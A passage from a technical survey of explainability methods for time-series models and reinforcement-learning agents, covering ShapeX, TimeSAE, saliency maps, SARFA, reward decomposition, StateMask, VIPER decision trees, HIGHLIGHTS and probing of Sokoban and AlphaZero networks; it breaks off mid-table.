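Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SHAPEX*, use shapelets to explain models that are already trained:

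1. Learn a small set of shapelets that distinguish the classes, match real stretches of data and differ from each other.
2. Mark the parts of a new series that match each shapelet.
3. Compute Shapley values with these parts as the features. To remove a part, draw a straight line between its two ends, which avoids sudden jumps.

ShapeX needs the model's outputs and labelled training data. To save time, it computes Shapley values only over combinations of connected segments.

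Huang and colleagues tested ShapeX on heartbeats, using the QRS complex, the sharp spike in each beat, as the correct answer. ShapeX scored 0.72 for area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.66 for TimeX++ and 0.42 for Integrated Gradients. Without the step that groups points into segments, ShapeX still scored 0.70, but it found much less of each spike. On 112 other datasets, ShapeX had the best average score in a test that removed the least important points first.

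However, ShapeX learns its shapelets from the correct labels, not from the model's predictions. If the model relies on something else, such as noise from one hospital's equipment, ShapeX may have no shapelet for it. The method also works only for single-variable series and needs tuning for each dataset.

*EXCODER* (Hahn, Königsfeld and colleagues, 2026) builds patterns into the classifier's input. It converts each series into a sequence of codes from a fixed list, with each code covering 25 time steps, and trains the classifier on the codes. During training, 10% or 15% of the codes are replaced with an "unknown" token so the classifier learns to handle missing parts. Integrated Gradients, RISE and LIME can then score the codes much as they score words. Hahn and colleagues report shorter explanations without a loss of accuracy, but their approach requires control over how the classifier is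 trained.

### TimeSAE

The sparse autoencoders for language models rewrite a model's activations. TimeSAE, which Oublal and colleagues released in January 2026, rewrites the input series instead:

1. An encoder turns the series x into a list of concepts, most of them zero.
2. A decoder uses the concepts to build a new series, x̃.
3. The original model f runs on both series, and training reduces any difference between its outputs.
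4. To measure a concept's effect, the user changes its value, decodes the result and runs f again.

The main part of the training objective is

‖x − x̃‖² + η · (number of active concepts) + ‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖²

Two further terms encourage the encoder to recognise new combinations of concepts and encourage changes to the same concept to have similar effects on the model. The decoder also shows which time steps and variables each concept influences, so the result can be shown as a heatmap.

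The last term of TimeSAE's objective depends on the model f, and its procedure for finding counterfactuals uses gradients that pass through f, although Oublal and colleagues describe the method as needing only the model's inputs and outputs. For a commercial model that returns only forecasts, the user would have to estimate these gradients. The team's library, TimeSAE-Lib, implements the method. Once trained, TimeSAE takes about 5 milliseconds per explanation, compared with at least 300 for Integrated Gradients.

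The best evidence for TimeSAE comes from the artificial spikes. Across 200 kinds of change to the shape, spacing or noise, TimeSAE's estimates of the effects on the model had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the true effects. On real heartbeats, TimeSAE scored 0.95, TimeX++ 0.93 and Integrated Gradients 0.79. TimeX++ had scored only 0.66 in the ShapeX paper, even though that paper also used a transformer and the QRS complex, so scores from different papers are not comparable.

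Some of the other results are less convincing. The paper reports scores of both 0.702 and 0.416 for TimeX on what appears to be the same test. It also says TimeSAE handles unfamiliar data better. When the researchers trained on one set of electricity records and tested on another, TimeSAE still had the best score, but it fell by 0.100, more than the 0.091 drop for TimeX++.

TimeSAE also scored between 0.65 and 0.77 on four tabular datasets, including census and heart-disease data, beating TimeX++ by about 0.06 to 0.08. Computing these scores requires a list of the columns that truly matter, which the paper doesn't give. The experiment shows that TimeSAE can run on tabular data, but not that its explanations are correct there.

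### A ranking can depend on the mix of classes

Researchers also use removal tests to compare explanations of time series. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* that explanations for one class can score higher on such a test, while explanations for the other class score higher when compared with the correct answer.

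Researchers hid a pattern, such as a wave or a pulse, in series of 150 noisy points. Both classes contained the same pattern, but it was either twice as strong or twice as long in class 1 as in class 0. On average across two networks and three attribution methods, the attribution scores matched the pattern's true location better for class 1 in seven of eight datasets. The removal test gave better results for class 0 in six of the eight. For individual series, the average correlation between the location match and the removal test result ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

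The removal test compares the model's confidence after removing the least important points with its confidence after removing the most important ones. The result lies between −1 and 1, and higher is better. The table uses one of the paper's networks, with a wave that is stronger in class 1. The last two columns show what the averages would be with different shares of each class:

| Method | Class 0 | Class 1 | Average, equal classes | Average, 90% class 0 |
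|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.778 | −0.067 | 0.356 | 0.694 |
| Occlusion | 0.561 | 0.231 | 0.396 | 0.528 |

Occlusion ranks first when the classes are the same size, and Integrated Gradients ranks first when 90% of the series belong to class 0, even though the network and the explanations are the same in both cases. A published ranking based on a single average could therefore reflect the mix of classes in the dataset. Researchers should report results for each class separately.

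A possible cause is that the network assigns unclear inputs to a default class. Removing points from a series of that class would barely change the prediction, even if the explanation was good.

Judging an explanation by the true location of the signal can also be wrong. It assumes that a good explanation covers the whole pattern, but a network can detect a sudden rise in level from its edge alone. Baer and colleagues tested only gradients, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, so their results don't show whether rankings of TimeX++, ShapeX or TimeSAE have the same problem. However, Ismail and colleagues had already found that the methods whose top points caused the steepest fall in accuracy often located the true signal worst.

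### Explaining a forecast

A classifier's explanation usually concerns one output, but a forecast contains many. In one of the TimeSAE experiments, the models use 48 hours of electricity data to predict the next 24. With seven variables, each forecast has 336 input values and 24 outputs, so there are 8,064 possible scores, one for each pair of input and output. The user has to decide whether to explain one hour, the daily peak or the total, because an input that raises the morning forecast may lower the evening one.

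The important inputs also change with the distance of the forecast. Suppose a model predicts tomorrow's demand as

0.7 × today + 0.3 × the same weekday last week

To predict demand for the day after tomorrow, the model uses its own forecast for tomorrow in place of today's demand. Today's demand then has a weight of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the remaining weight is on two days from last week. A method that treats the first forecast as a fixed input would give today's demand no credit, which is the same mistake that CAGE corrects for written reasoning.

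One advantage of forecasts is that additive scores have the same units as the forecast. Schlegel and Keim describe a chart that avoids heatmaps by drawing each variable's contribution as a bar above or below the forecast line. But a forecast has no opposite class for a counterfactual to reach, so the user has to name a target, such as demand below a certain level.

Tests of explanations also have to change for time series. *An Empirical Study of Explainable AI Techniques on Deep Learning Models* (Schlegel, Keim and colleagues, 2020) proposes removing the points an explanation marks as important, then measuring accuracy for classifiers and prediction error for forecasts. But if a faulty sensor reading distorts a forecast, removing it reduces the error even though the model relied on it, so the change in the forecast itself is a better measure of what the model used.

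### Time-series foundation models

Many recent forecasters are foundation models, large networks pre-trained on many datasets so they can forecast a new series without further training. Oublal and colleagues applied TimeSAE to several of them. In their example heatmaps, pre-trained models such as Chronos and TimeGPT relied mostly on the last part of the 48-hour history, while Informer, which was trained on the dataset itself, also used the hours around 10 and 30.

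In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to the activations of six layers in a version of Chronos with 710 million parameters. Mishra switched off 392 units one at a time, and the forecasts got worse every time. The largest effects were in a middle layer, where 1,024 of the 8,192 units responded to upward jumps in level and only 45 to seasonal patterns. Mishra concludes that the model relies on detecting abrupt changes rather than cycles.

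This conclusion is uncertain. Mishra compared each result with the unmodified model, so the measured errors include those the autoencoder makes when it copies the activations. These copying errors may explain why every removal made the forecasts worse. In the largest test, which covered 200 units in the last encoder layer, the forecast error rose by almost the same amount each time (mean 2.37, standard deviation 0.03). The effects in the middle layer varied much more, so some units there probably matter more than others. But 83% of the units have no label, and the experiments used only one family of electricity datasets.

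Cycles probably also matter to such models in general. *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) estimates that almost half of the training datasets for two newer models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5, are cyclical, following patterns such as day and night or the working week.

*Dynamical Parameters* (2026) studies four foundation models using series generated from known mathematical laws. It measures separately whether a model's activations contain a law's parameters and whether its forecasts respond to them. The activations can contain the parameters even when the forecasts don't respond to them.

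## Why did a reinforcement-learning agent take this action?

An agent's actions change what it sees next, unlike a weather forecast, which doesn't change the weather. For example, a robot that turns down the left aisle may never find out what was in the right one. The benefit of an action may also come much later.

Agents deal with delayed benefits by estimating the return, in which later rewards usually count for less:

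G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return after the agent takes action a in state s. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a warehouse robot's battery is almost flat. If the robot delivers its parcel first, it earns 1 and then stops permanently, so Q is 1. If it recharges first, it earns nothing now but earns 1 for a delivery in each of the next three steps, so Q is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 2.44. The state value V(s) is the expected return if the agent follows its policy from s. Some agents learn only a policy and V, so they have no Q-values to inspect.

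In Saulières's survey, published in October 2026, 176 papers explain a whole policy, 90 explain a single action and only 13 explain a sequence of interactions. Captum and shap work on a policy network as on any other network, but most methods designed for agents are released as research code.

### Heatmaps for game-playing agents

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur one small region of the screen at a time and measure how much the agent's output changes:

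S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

where π(I) is the list of raw action scores for frame I, and I′ is the same frame with the blur. A second heatmap does the same for V. The method needs only the network's outputs, not a simulator or Q-values.

To test the heatmap method, the team trained some agents on frames with extra "hint" pixels that encoded an expert player's most likely move. Control agents got random pixels instead. Both kinds played at least as well as people and looked the same in play, but the heatmaps showed which agents relied on the hints.

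The team then showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, first without heatmaps and then with them. The number who correctly picked the control agent as more robust rose from 11 (35.5%) to 18 (58.1%). A second viewing could explain part of the gain, but students generally said they had changed their minds because the other agent focused on "the green dots", the hint pixels.

These heatmaps combine the effects on all actions. In chess, removing the white queen makes almost every move worse, so the queen looks important even if it has nothing to do with the move the agent chose. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, propose SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), which focuses on the chosen action:

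1. Remove a feature, such as a chess piece, and compute the Q-values again.
2. Convert the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, using a softmax. Δp is the fall in the chosen action's share.
3. Measure how much the other actions' shares changed relative to each other, using the KL divergence D, and compute K = 1/(1 + D).
4. Combine the two numbers: S = 2KΔp/(K + Δp).

Suppose the chosen move has a Q-value of 2 and two alternatives have 1 each:

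| Piece removed | New Q-values (chosen move first) | Δp | K | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Knight | 0, 1, 1 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.59 |
| Pawn | 2, 3, 1 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.46 |

Without the pawn, one of the alternatives becomes better than the chosen move. Puri and colleagues consider such a piece irrelevant, and SARFA lowers its score, though not by much in this example. But a person who asks why the agent didn't play the alternative would want to see the pawn, because the pawn makes that move worse.

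SARFA needs Q-values for both the original and the altered states. To test it, Puri and colleagues gave forty chess players fifteen puzzles each. The players solved 72% with SARFA's heatmaps, 57% without any, 41% with those of Greydanus and colleagues, and 25% with an older method that uses only the chosen move's Q-value. Puri and colleagues' text describes the last method as marginally better than no heatmap, which contradicts these figures. The heatmaps explained moves by Stockfish, a very strong chess program, so a good heatmap hinted at the solution. The study therefore shows that SARFA gives useful hints, but not that it describes Stockfish's computation correctly.

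### Testing claims about heatmaps

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims that used saliency maps as evidence about agents, only three of which came with further evidence. They then tested three claims of their own, using versions of Atari games that let them edit the game's state instead of its pixels.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks and can score quickly by opening a tunnel through it. Heatmaps often highlight the area around the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the whole wall sideways, the heatmap highlighted the tunnel less on the left and more on the right. The agent's response therefore depended on where the tunnel was.

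In heatmaps for Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's character. The researchers froze the score, made it count down or replaced it with random numbers. The agent then earned less reward, and the size of the drop depended on the change, but the heatmaps stayed almost the same. In another test, enemies seemed to become brighter in the heatmaps as they approached the player, but moving them closer or further away had almost no effect on their brightness.

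Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behavior rather than explaining it. Their results cast more doubt on how people interpret heatmaps than on the heatmaps themselves. In Amidar, the heatmap correctly showed that the agent depended on the score, but only the experiment showed which changes to the score would make the agent perform worse.

### Altered states

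A counterfactual for an agent is an altered state, similar to the original, in which the agent would have acted differently. Saulières found only five papers on these counterfactuals. Matthew Olson and colleagues train a generative network to redraw a game screen so that the agent would choose a different action. Their method needs recorded states and actions, as well as the agent's internal activations.

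Olson's method can produce unhelpful results. For example, to show when a Ms. Pac-Man agent would move left instead of right, it produced a screen without Ms. Pac-Man. A later method by Tobias Huber and colleagues, which needs only recorded states and actions, placed her in a safe part of the maze on the left. But even a realistic screen may show a situation the agent could never reach from its current position. Jasmina Gajcin and Ivana Dusparic avoid this by searching for a sequence of actions that leads to the altered state.

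### Shapley values for behaviour, outcomes and predictions

At least 13 papers have applied SHAP to agents, such as those that control traffic lights or respond to power-grid emergencies. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) points out that SHAP scores can explain what the agent does, what return it gets, or what return somebody would predict.

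In their example, a self-driving car follows road signs that show a direction and a distance. The first sign says "right, 10 miles" and the second "left, 2 miles". At the first junction, both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes. At the second, a right turn takes the car off the map and ends the trip. Each turn costs 1 and arriving earns 10, so the expected return is 8 at the first junction and 9 at the second. With conditional removal, the Shapley values at the first junction are:

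| What the scores explain | Nothing known | Both known | Direction | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: the chance of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outcome: the return the car gets | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction: an observer's estimate of the return | 8.5 | 8 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign makes the car turn right but has no effect on its return, because a left turn would have been just as good. An observer who can't see the sign predicts a return of 8.5, the average for the two junctions. Seeing either part of the sign, the direction or the distance, is enough to correct the prediction to 8. At the second junction, the sign affects the return, because without it the car would turn at random and its expected return would be 4 instead of 9. This difference of 5 is divided equally between direction and distance, 2.5 each.

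In the first row, distance gets half the credit even if the car never uses it. Marginal removal would give direction the full 0.5, but Beechey and colleagues mostly avoid it because it would run the policy on signs that don't exist, such as "right, 2 miles".

An earlier paper by the same team, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), warns that Shapley values for V or Q explain only those functions' predictions, not the agent's behaviour or performance. Explaining behaviour requires the policy's outputs and a record of the states it visits, while explaining predictions requires the value function's outputs and the same record. Explaining outcomes requires a simulator, or accurate Q-values if the agent can't return to the same state. Exact Shapley values take too long to compute when there are many features or states, a problem that *Approximating Shapley Explanations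 in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses.

### Reward decomposition

Instead of scoring what the agent sees, reward decomposition shows what it expects to gain. The developer divides the reward into named types, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each. The total is their sum:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Suppose an agent that lands a spacecraft has to choose between actions A and B:

| Type of reward | A | B | A minus B |
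|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Crash risk | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| Landing | +6 | +7 | −1 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | +1 |

The agent chooses A because A's advantage of 3 on crash risk outweighs its two disadvantages of 1 each. The last column is a reward difference explanation (RDX). When there are many types of reward, a minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) gives the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages, which here is crash risk alone.

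This method needs Q-values, a known reward structure and control of training. The explanation uses the same numbers the agent uses to choose, so it is faithful even when the agent's estimate of the crash risk is wrong. But it doesn't show why the agent's estimate of that risk is higher for B. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) suggests adding a saliency map for each type of reward.

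*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) tested reward decomposition with agents that drove on a highway or played Pac-Man. Participants judged which of two types of reward an agent preferred. Reward decomposition improved their answers in both settings, and adding a summary of the agent's behaviour did not improve them further overall. The task suited the method because participants could read the answer from the chart. One wrote that "the graph clearly shows the preference for normal pills".

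People may find an explanation easier to follow when they can watch what would have happened. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) introduces COViz, which shows the outcomes of the agent's action and an alternative action side by side. COViz needs a simulator but doesn't require splitting the reward into parts, although the paper also combines the two methods.

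### Causal chains

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, explain an action by tracing its effects to the agent's goal. They use a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players construct buildings, train an army and destroy the enemy:

1. A person draws a graph of what affects what. For example, supply depots and barracks affect the size of the army, which affects how many enemy units and buildings the agent destroys.
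2. While the agent trains, the software records its states, actions and rewards, and uses regression to estimate the strength of each link.
3. To answer "why this action?", the software follows the graph from the action to the goal and reports only the first and last links.
4. To answer "why not that action?", it traces the chains of both actions and reports where they differ.

To explain why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks, the system compares the one existing depot with the recommended three, a number it calculates from its equations. Its explanation is that more supply depots are desirable because the agent's goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

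The method needs recorded behaviour and the hand-drawn graph, but no Q-values. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) learns the graph from data, though a person still has to divide the environment into meaningful variables. In both cases the chain describes how the game works, but the agent may have learned to build depots without representing anything like that chain. Madumal and colleagues partly address this by checking whether their equations can predict the agent's next action.

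Studies with people are uncommon in this field, and Saulières counts 55 among 238 papers. In one by Madumal and colleagues, 120 participants watched StarCraft II agents, read explanations of their behaviour and predicted what the agents would do next. According to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey by Erika Puiutta and Eric Veith, explanations based on causal chains led to significantly better predictions and greater satisfaction than other explanations, but not to significantly more trust. A good explanation should reduce trust in a bad agent, so the trust result isn't necessarily a failure.

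### Which steps decided the outcome?

When an agent loses a game after a thousand moves, a developer first needs to know which moves to examine. One simple approach is to look for states where the best action has a much higher Q-value than the average action. If all actions in a state have the same Q-value, the choice can't have mattered.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, test this by making the agent act at random. They leave the agent unchanged and train a second network to decide, at each step, whether to replace the agent's action with a random one. The second network has to keep

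|average return with random actions − original average return|

as small as possible while still replacing a minimum share of the actions. The steps it leaves alone are the important ones. In Pong, the agent can move at random while the ball flies towards its opponent, but not when the ball is about to reach its own paddle. StateMask needs a simulator and the agent's actions, but no Q-values or access to the agent's network.

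Across ten games, the random actions changed the average return by about 5%. Cheng and colleagues also replaced the actions in the most important stretch of each game and measured the effect on the final reward. In every game, the stretches StateMask found were more important than those found by three other methods, but its training uses almost the same procedure as the test, which gave it an advantage. When the researchers used the explanations to attack 10% of an agent's steps, its win rate in Pong fell by 85 percentage points with StateMask and 63 with EDGE, an earlier method. In Connect 4 the falls were 35 and 33, a difference within the variation between runs. *RICE* (2024), a later method, reports similar fidelity to StateMask with much faster training.

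Cheng and colleagues also asked 41 people to watch videos of a football-like game and choose the explanation that best matched their intuition. StateMask won 71% of the votes for a nearly optimal agent and 59% for a weaker one. These votes measure plausibility, not faithfulness. StateMask can miss steps whose effects cancel out, such as a serious mistake followed by a brilliant recovery.

If there is no simulator, recordings may be enough to find the states that mattered. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) trains a network to predict the return from a video of an episode, then masks parts of the video to find the states on which the prediction depends. But a state can predict the result without having caused it. In Pong, a frame in which the ball has already passed the paddle shows that the point is lost, but no action at that stage could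 have saved it.

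## How can an agent's whole policy be explained?

A company that wants to use a robot in its warehouse needs to know how the robot will behave in general, including in situations nobody has examined. Explanations of single actions don't show this. To explain a whole policy, researchers have written policies in a form people can read, selected clips that represent an agent's behaviour, and looked for plans and concepts inside its network.

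Readable policies are the most common approach. Saulières counts 54 papers in which the agent's own policy is readable and 34 in which a readable surrogate imitates an already trained agent. The first count is somewhat broad, because it includes 12 papers whose goal was not to make a policy readable.

### Copying a policy into a decision tree

The obvious way to turn a network into a decision tree is to record the network's play and train the tree to predict its actions. But the tree will make small mistakes, which lead it into states that the network never visited and for which the tree has no training data. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, avoids this by also collecting data while the tree plays:

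1. Let the network play, and record each state and the action it chose.
2. Draw a training sample from these records, favouring states where a mistake is costly, and fit a tree to it.
3. Let the tree play, and record what the network would have done in each state the tree reached.
4. Add these records to the old ones and return to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the best tree.

The weight of a state in step 2 is

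w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

which is the difference between the expected return under the network's policy and the return after the worst possible action. In an empty corridor, where the robot's two actions are worth 10 and 9.8, the weight is 0.2. At the top of a staircase, where they are worth 10 and −50, it is 60, so VIPER samples that state 300 times as often. A small tree can't copy the network everywhere, and this weighting makes it more accurate where errors matter most. To play Atari Pong perfectly, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes, while an older method without the weights needed 7,967.

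VIPER needs a simulator, the network's actions, and either its Q-values or the logarithms of its action probabilities. Scikit-learn can fit the tree. The state must consist of named variables, because a tree that tests the brightness of single pixels would be unreadable. The Pong network saw pixels, but its tree used numbers such as the position and speed of the ball. Other researchers extract the objects in a picture and their coordinates, then train a tree on those.

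Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, converted ten networks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves. The table compares some of their results with VIPER's:

| Task | Source | Size of tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Bastani and colleagues | 3 nodes | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | Bastani and colleagues | 31 nodes | 250 | 250 |
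| Atari Pong | Bastani and colleagues | 769 nodes | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated runner | Bastani and colleagues | 9,757 nodes | 4,014 | 4,189 |
| Half-cheetah | Ringer and Tokic | up to 1,024 leaves | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Walker2D, a simulated walker | Ringer and Tokic | up to 1,024 leaves | 1,815 | 3,917 |
| Lunar lander | Ringer and Tokic | up to 1,024 leaves | 233 | 149 |

Trees can match networks on simple tasks, but on the running and walking tasks, Ringer and Tokic's trees lost about half the reward. On half-cheetah, a tree needed thousands of nodes to come close to the network's performance. Some of those nodes may be unnecessary, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size. But *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that VIPER does badly whenever a tree fits the network's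 policy poorly, and better sampling can't change that.

### Does a tree with thousands of nodes explain anything?

A tree with 9,757 nodes has 4,879 leaves. If it is reasonably balanced, each decision depends on only 12 or 13 tests, so a person can follow any single decision. But nobody can learn the whole policy from 4,879 rules, so the tree is usable only as a local explanation.

A computer can still check a tree that is too large to read. Bastani and colleagues used a solver to look for situations where the 31-node tree would lose at simplified Pong. The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle swung back and forth and could miss. They added a rule for this case, and the solver then proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. The proof required the exact rules of the game, which they did not have for Atari Pong. It also applies only to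 the tree. The original network did not lose in that situation, but it might lose in others, so the company would have to run the tree in its robot to benefit from the proof.

Ringer and Tokic make trees smaller by pruning the branches that the agent uses least. They undo any cut that lowers the reward too much, because some rarely used branches are essential. They reduced the cart-pole tree to six leaves without losing performance. For one version of lunar lander, the tree kept 90% of the network's reward with 1,024 leaves, 52% with 116 and 78% with 32. The rise from 52% to 78% is probably partly noise, since rewards varied a lot between episodes. Ringer and Tokic measure readability by counting leaves and acknowledge that only a study with people could show whether this is a good measure.

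Policy graphs show what happens after an action, which even a small tree does not. In Nicholay Topin and Manuela Veloso's version, each node is a group of similar states in which the agent takes the same action, and each arrow gives the probability of moving to another group. A graph for the warehouse robot could show that it usually goes from "battery low" to "charging" and then to "delivering". Building a policy graph requires the policy, its value function and recorded behaviour.

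### Policies that are readable from the start

Training a readable policy directly avoids the loss of reward that comes from converting a trained network into one. SYMPOL, a method in the thesis *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), trains a decision tree by reinforcement learning. Its trees could have up to 255 nodes but averaged 50.5 after pruning. On several control tasks, they earned significantly more reward than trees from other methods.

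A policy can also be a program. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) presents a program for factories that chooses between standard scheduling rules. One line selects the job with the most work remaining if

1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0

where AO measures how many operations are available and ST how much their durations vary. If AO is 1 and the other three inputs are 0, the program chooses this rule whenever ST is below about 1.2. A manager can see that varied durations count against the rule, but not why the weight is 1.84. The programming language also limits the policy. *DiPRL* (2026) warns that if the best strategy needs a loop and the language has none, the result may be readable but worse. Neither paper tested its programs on people.

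Language models can now write such policies in ordinary code. *Code to Control* (2026) used 120 calls to a language model to produce controllers for six Atari games. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026), Zhang, Cui and colleagues gave a coding agent each environment's source code and let it write, test and revise a policy. These programs matched or outperformed conventional reinforcement learning on a range of tasks with far less experience, and they run without the language model.

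This weakens the case for training an opaque agent when the environment's code is available. A real warehouse has no source code, though a simulator of it does. These programs also replace an agent rather than explain it, so they don't help a company understand a robot it already has.

### Summaries of behaviour

Watching a robot for a week would mostly show it driving down empty corridors. HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir proposed in 2018, selects short clips instead. It runs the agent and computes the importance of every state:

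I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

This equals VIPER's weight if the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value. The corridor again gets 0.2 and the staircase 60, so the summary shows the staircase, with a few time steps before and after it for context. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, avoids choosing similar clips.

HIGHLIGHTS requires Q-values and recordings of the agent. It doesn't require named variables, because people watch the clips, so it suits agents that take raw pixels as input. Its weakness is that it relies on the agent's own Q-value estimates, which can be wrong. If the agent wrongly values both actions at the staircase at about 10, the importance is close to zero and the summary leaves out the place where the robot will fall.

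In the original study, HIGHLIGHTS summaries helped people judge which Pac-Man agents were more capable. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) later compared summaries showing one kind of moment with summaries that mixed several kinds, and found that variety was crucial for understanding an agent's strengths and limitations.

Tobias Huber and colleagues combined summaries with saliency maps in 2021. People who saw important states understood the agents significantly better than people who saw randomly chosen ones, but adding saliency maps made no significant difference in most cases. The maps had a clearer effect when Greydanus and colleagues added them to ordinary videos of Breakout play. Without the maps, 21 of 31 students thought that the agent trained with hint pixels relied mainly on the ball, whereas 21 named the hint pixels when the maps were shown.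 Saliency maps may help most when an agent has a single glaring fault that is visible on the screen, as this one did.

Users can also choose which clips to watch. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a system that finds clips matching a user's query, such as a car changing lanes and then crashing, and reports that it helped people identify faulty behaviour. This partly solves the staircase problem, because the user's query determines which clips are shown, rather than the agent's Q-values. However, users have to suspect a fault before they can search for it.

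*From Actions to Words* (2025) uses a language model to write the summary from records of the agent's behaviour. Participants preferred these summaries to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos and matched them to the right agent at least as accurately. The approach needs states that can be described in words, because the records must first be turned into text.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Clips show what an agent did, but not whether it planned to. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network had no built-in model of the game or planning procedure.

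The researchers trained probes, simple linear classifiers that read the network's activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both were far more accurate than probes given only the board. The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows. The routes grew from both ends, and some changed when the initial route ran into an obstacle. The predictions became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, as one would expect if the network was still computing its plan.

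A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plans. They built levels with a short and a long route and altered the activations to represent the long one. The intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route:

| Layer | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
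|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is good evidence that the plans affect the agent's actions. The comparison with random probes matters because disturbing the network at random also produced the long route fairly often.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, showed that an agent's plan can be found without probes. In a similar network that saw the board as pixels, they found 59 channels (grids of activations that match the board) that directly represent future moves. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Changing the channels also steered the agent more reliably than using probes to change activations. The probes had picked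 up some channels that were only correlated with the plan.

They then used this knowledge to predict a change that would help the network on larger boards. It had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but strengthening the connections that extend a path let it solve a 40 by 40 level. An explanation that lets people predictably improve the model is unlikely to fit by coincidence, although this one leaves 21 channels unlabelled.

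This kind of work requires access to the network's activations and the ability to change them, but it doesn't require named variables as input. Sokoban makes the work easier because each position in the network corresponds to a square on the board. There is no such correspondence for a robot that sees through a camera.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

The Sokoban researchers knew roughly what to look for, but some of the useful concepts in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became stronger than any person at chess by playing against itself, may have no human name. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed in 2022 that many human concepts can be read from its network, although it had never seen a human game. But in another strong chess network, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) identified human concepts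 with up to 85% accuracy in early layers and only 50–65% in deeper ones.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, therefore searched for concepts without labels. Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the one it preferred with worse ones and looked for a concept vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that satisfies

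v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t

where zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations in the better and the worse continuation. The concept is then more strongly present in the plan AlphaZero chose. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.)

The researchers kept one of these vectors only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn its concept from examples, and this selection removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because activations from human games could represent them too well. An earlier version of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), also reports that amplifying a concept inside the network changed AlphaZero's moves.

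Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. They solved some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
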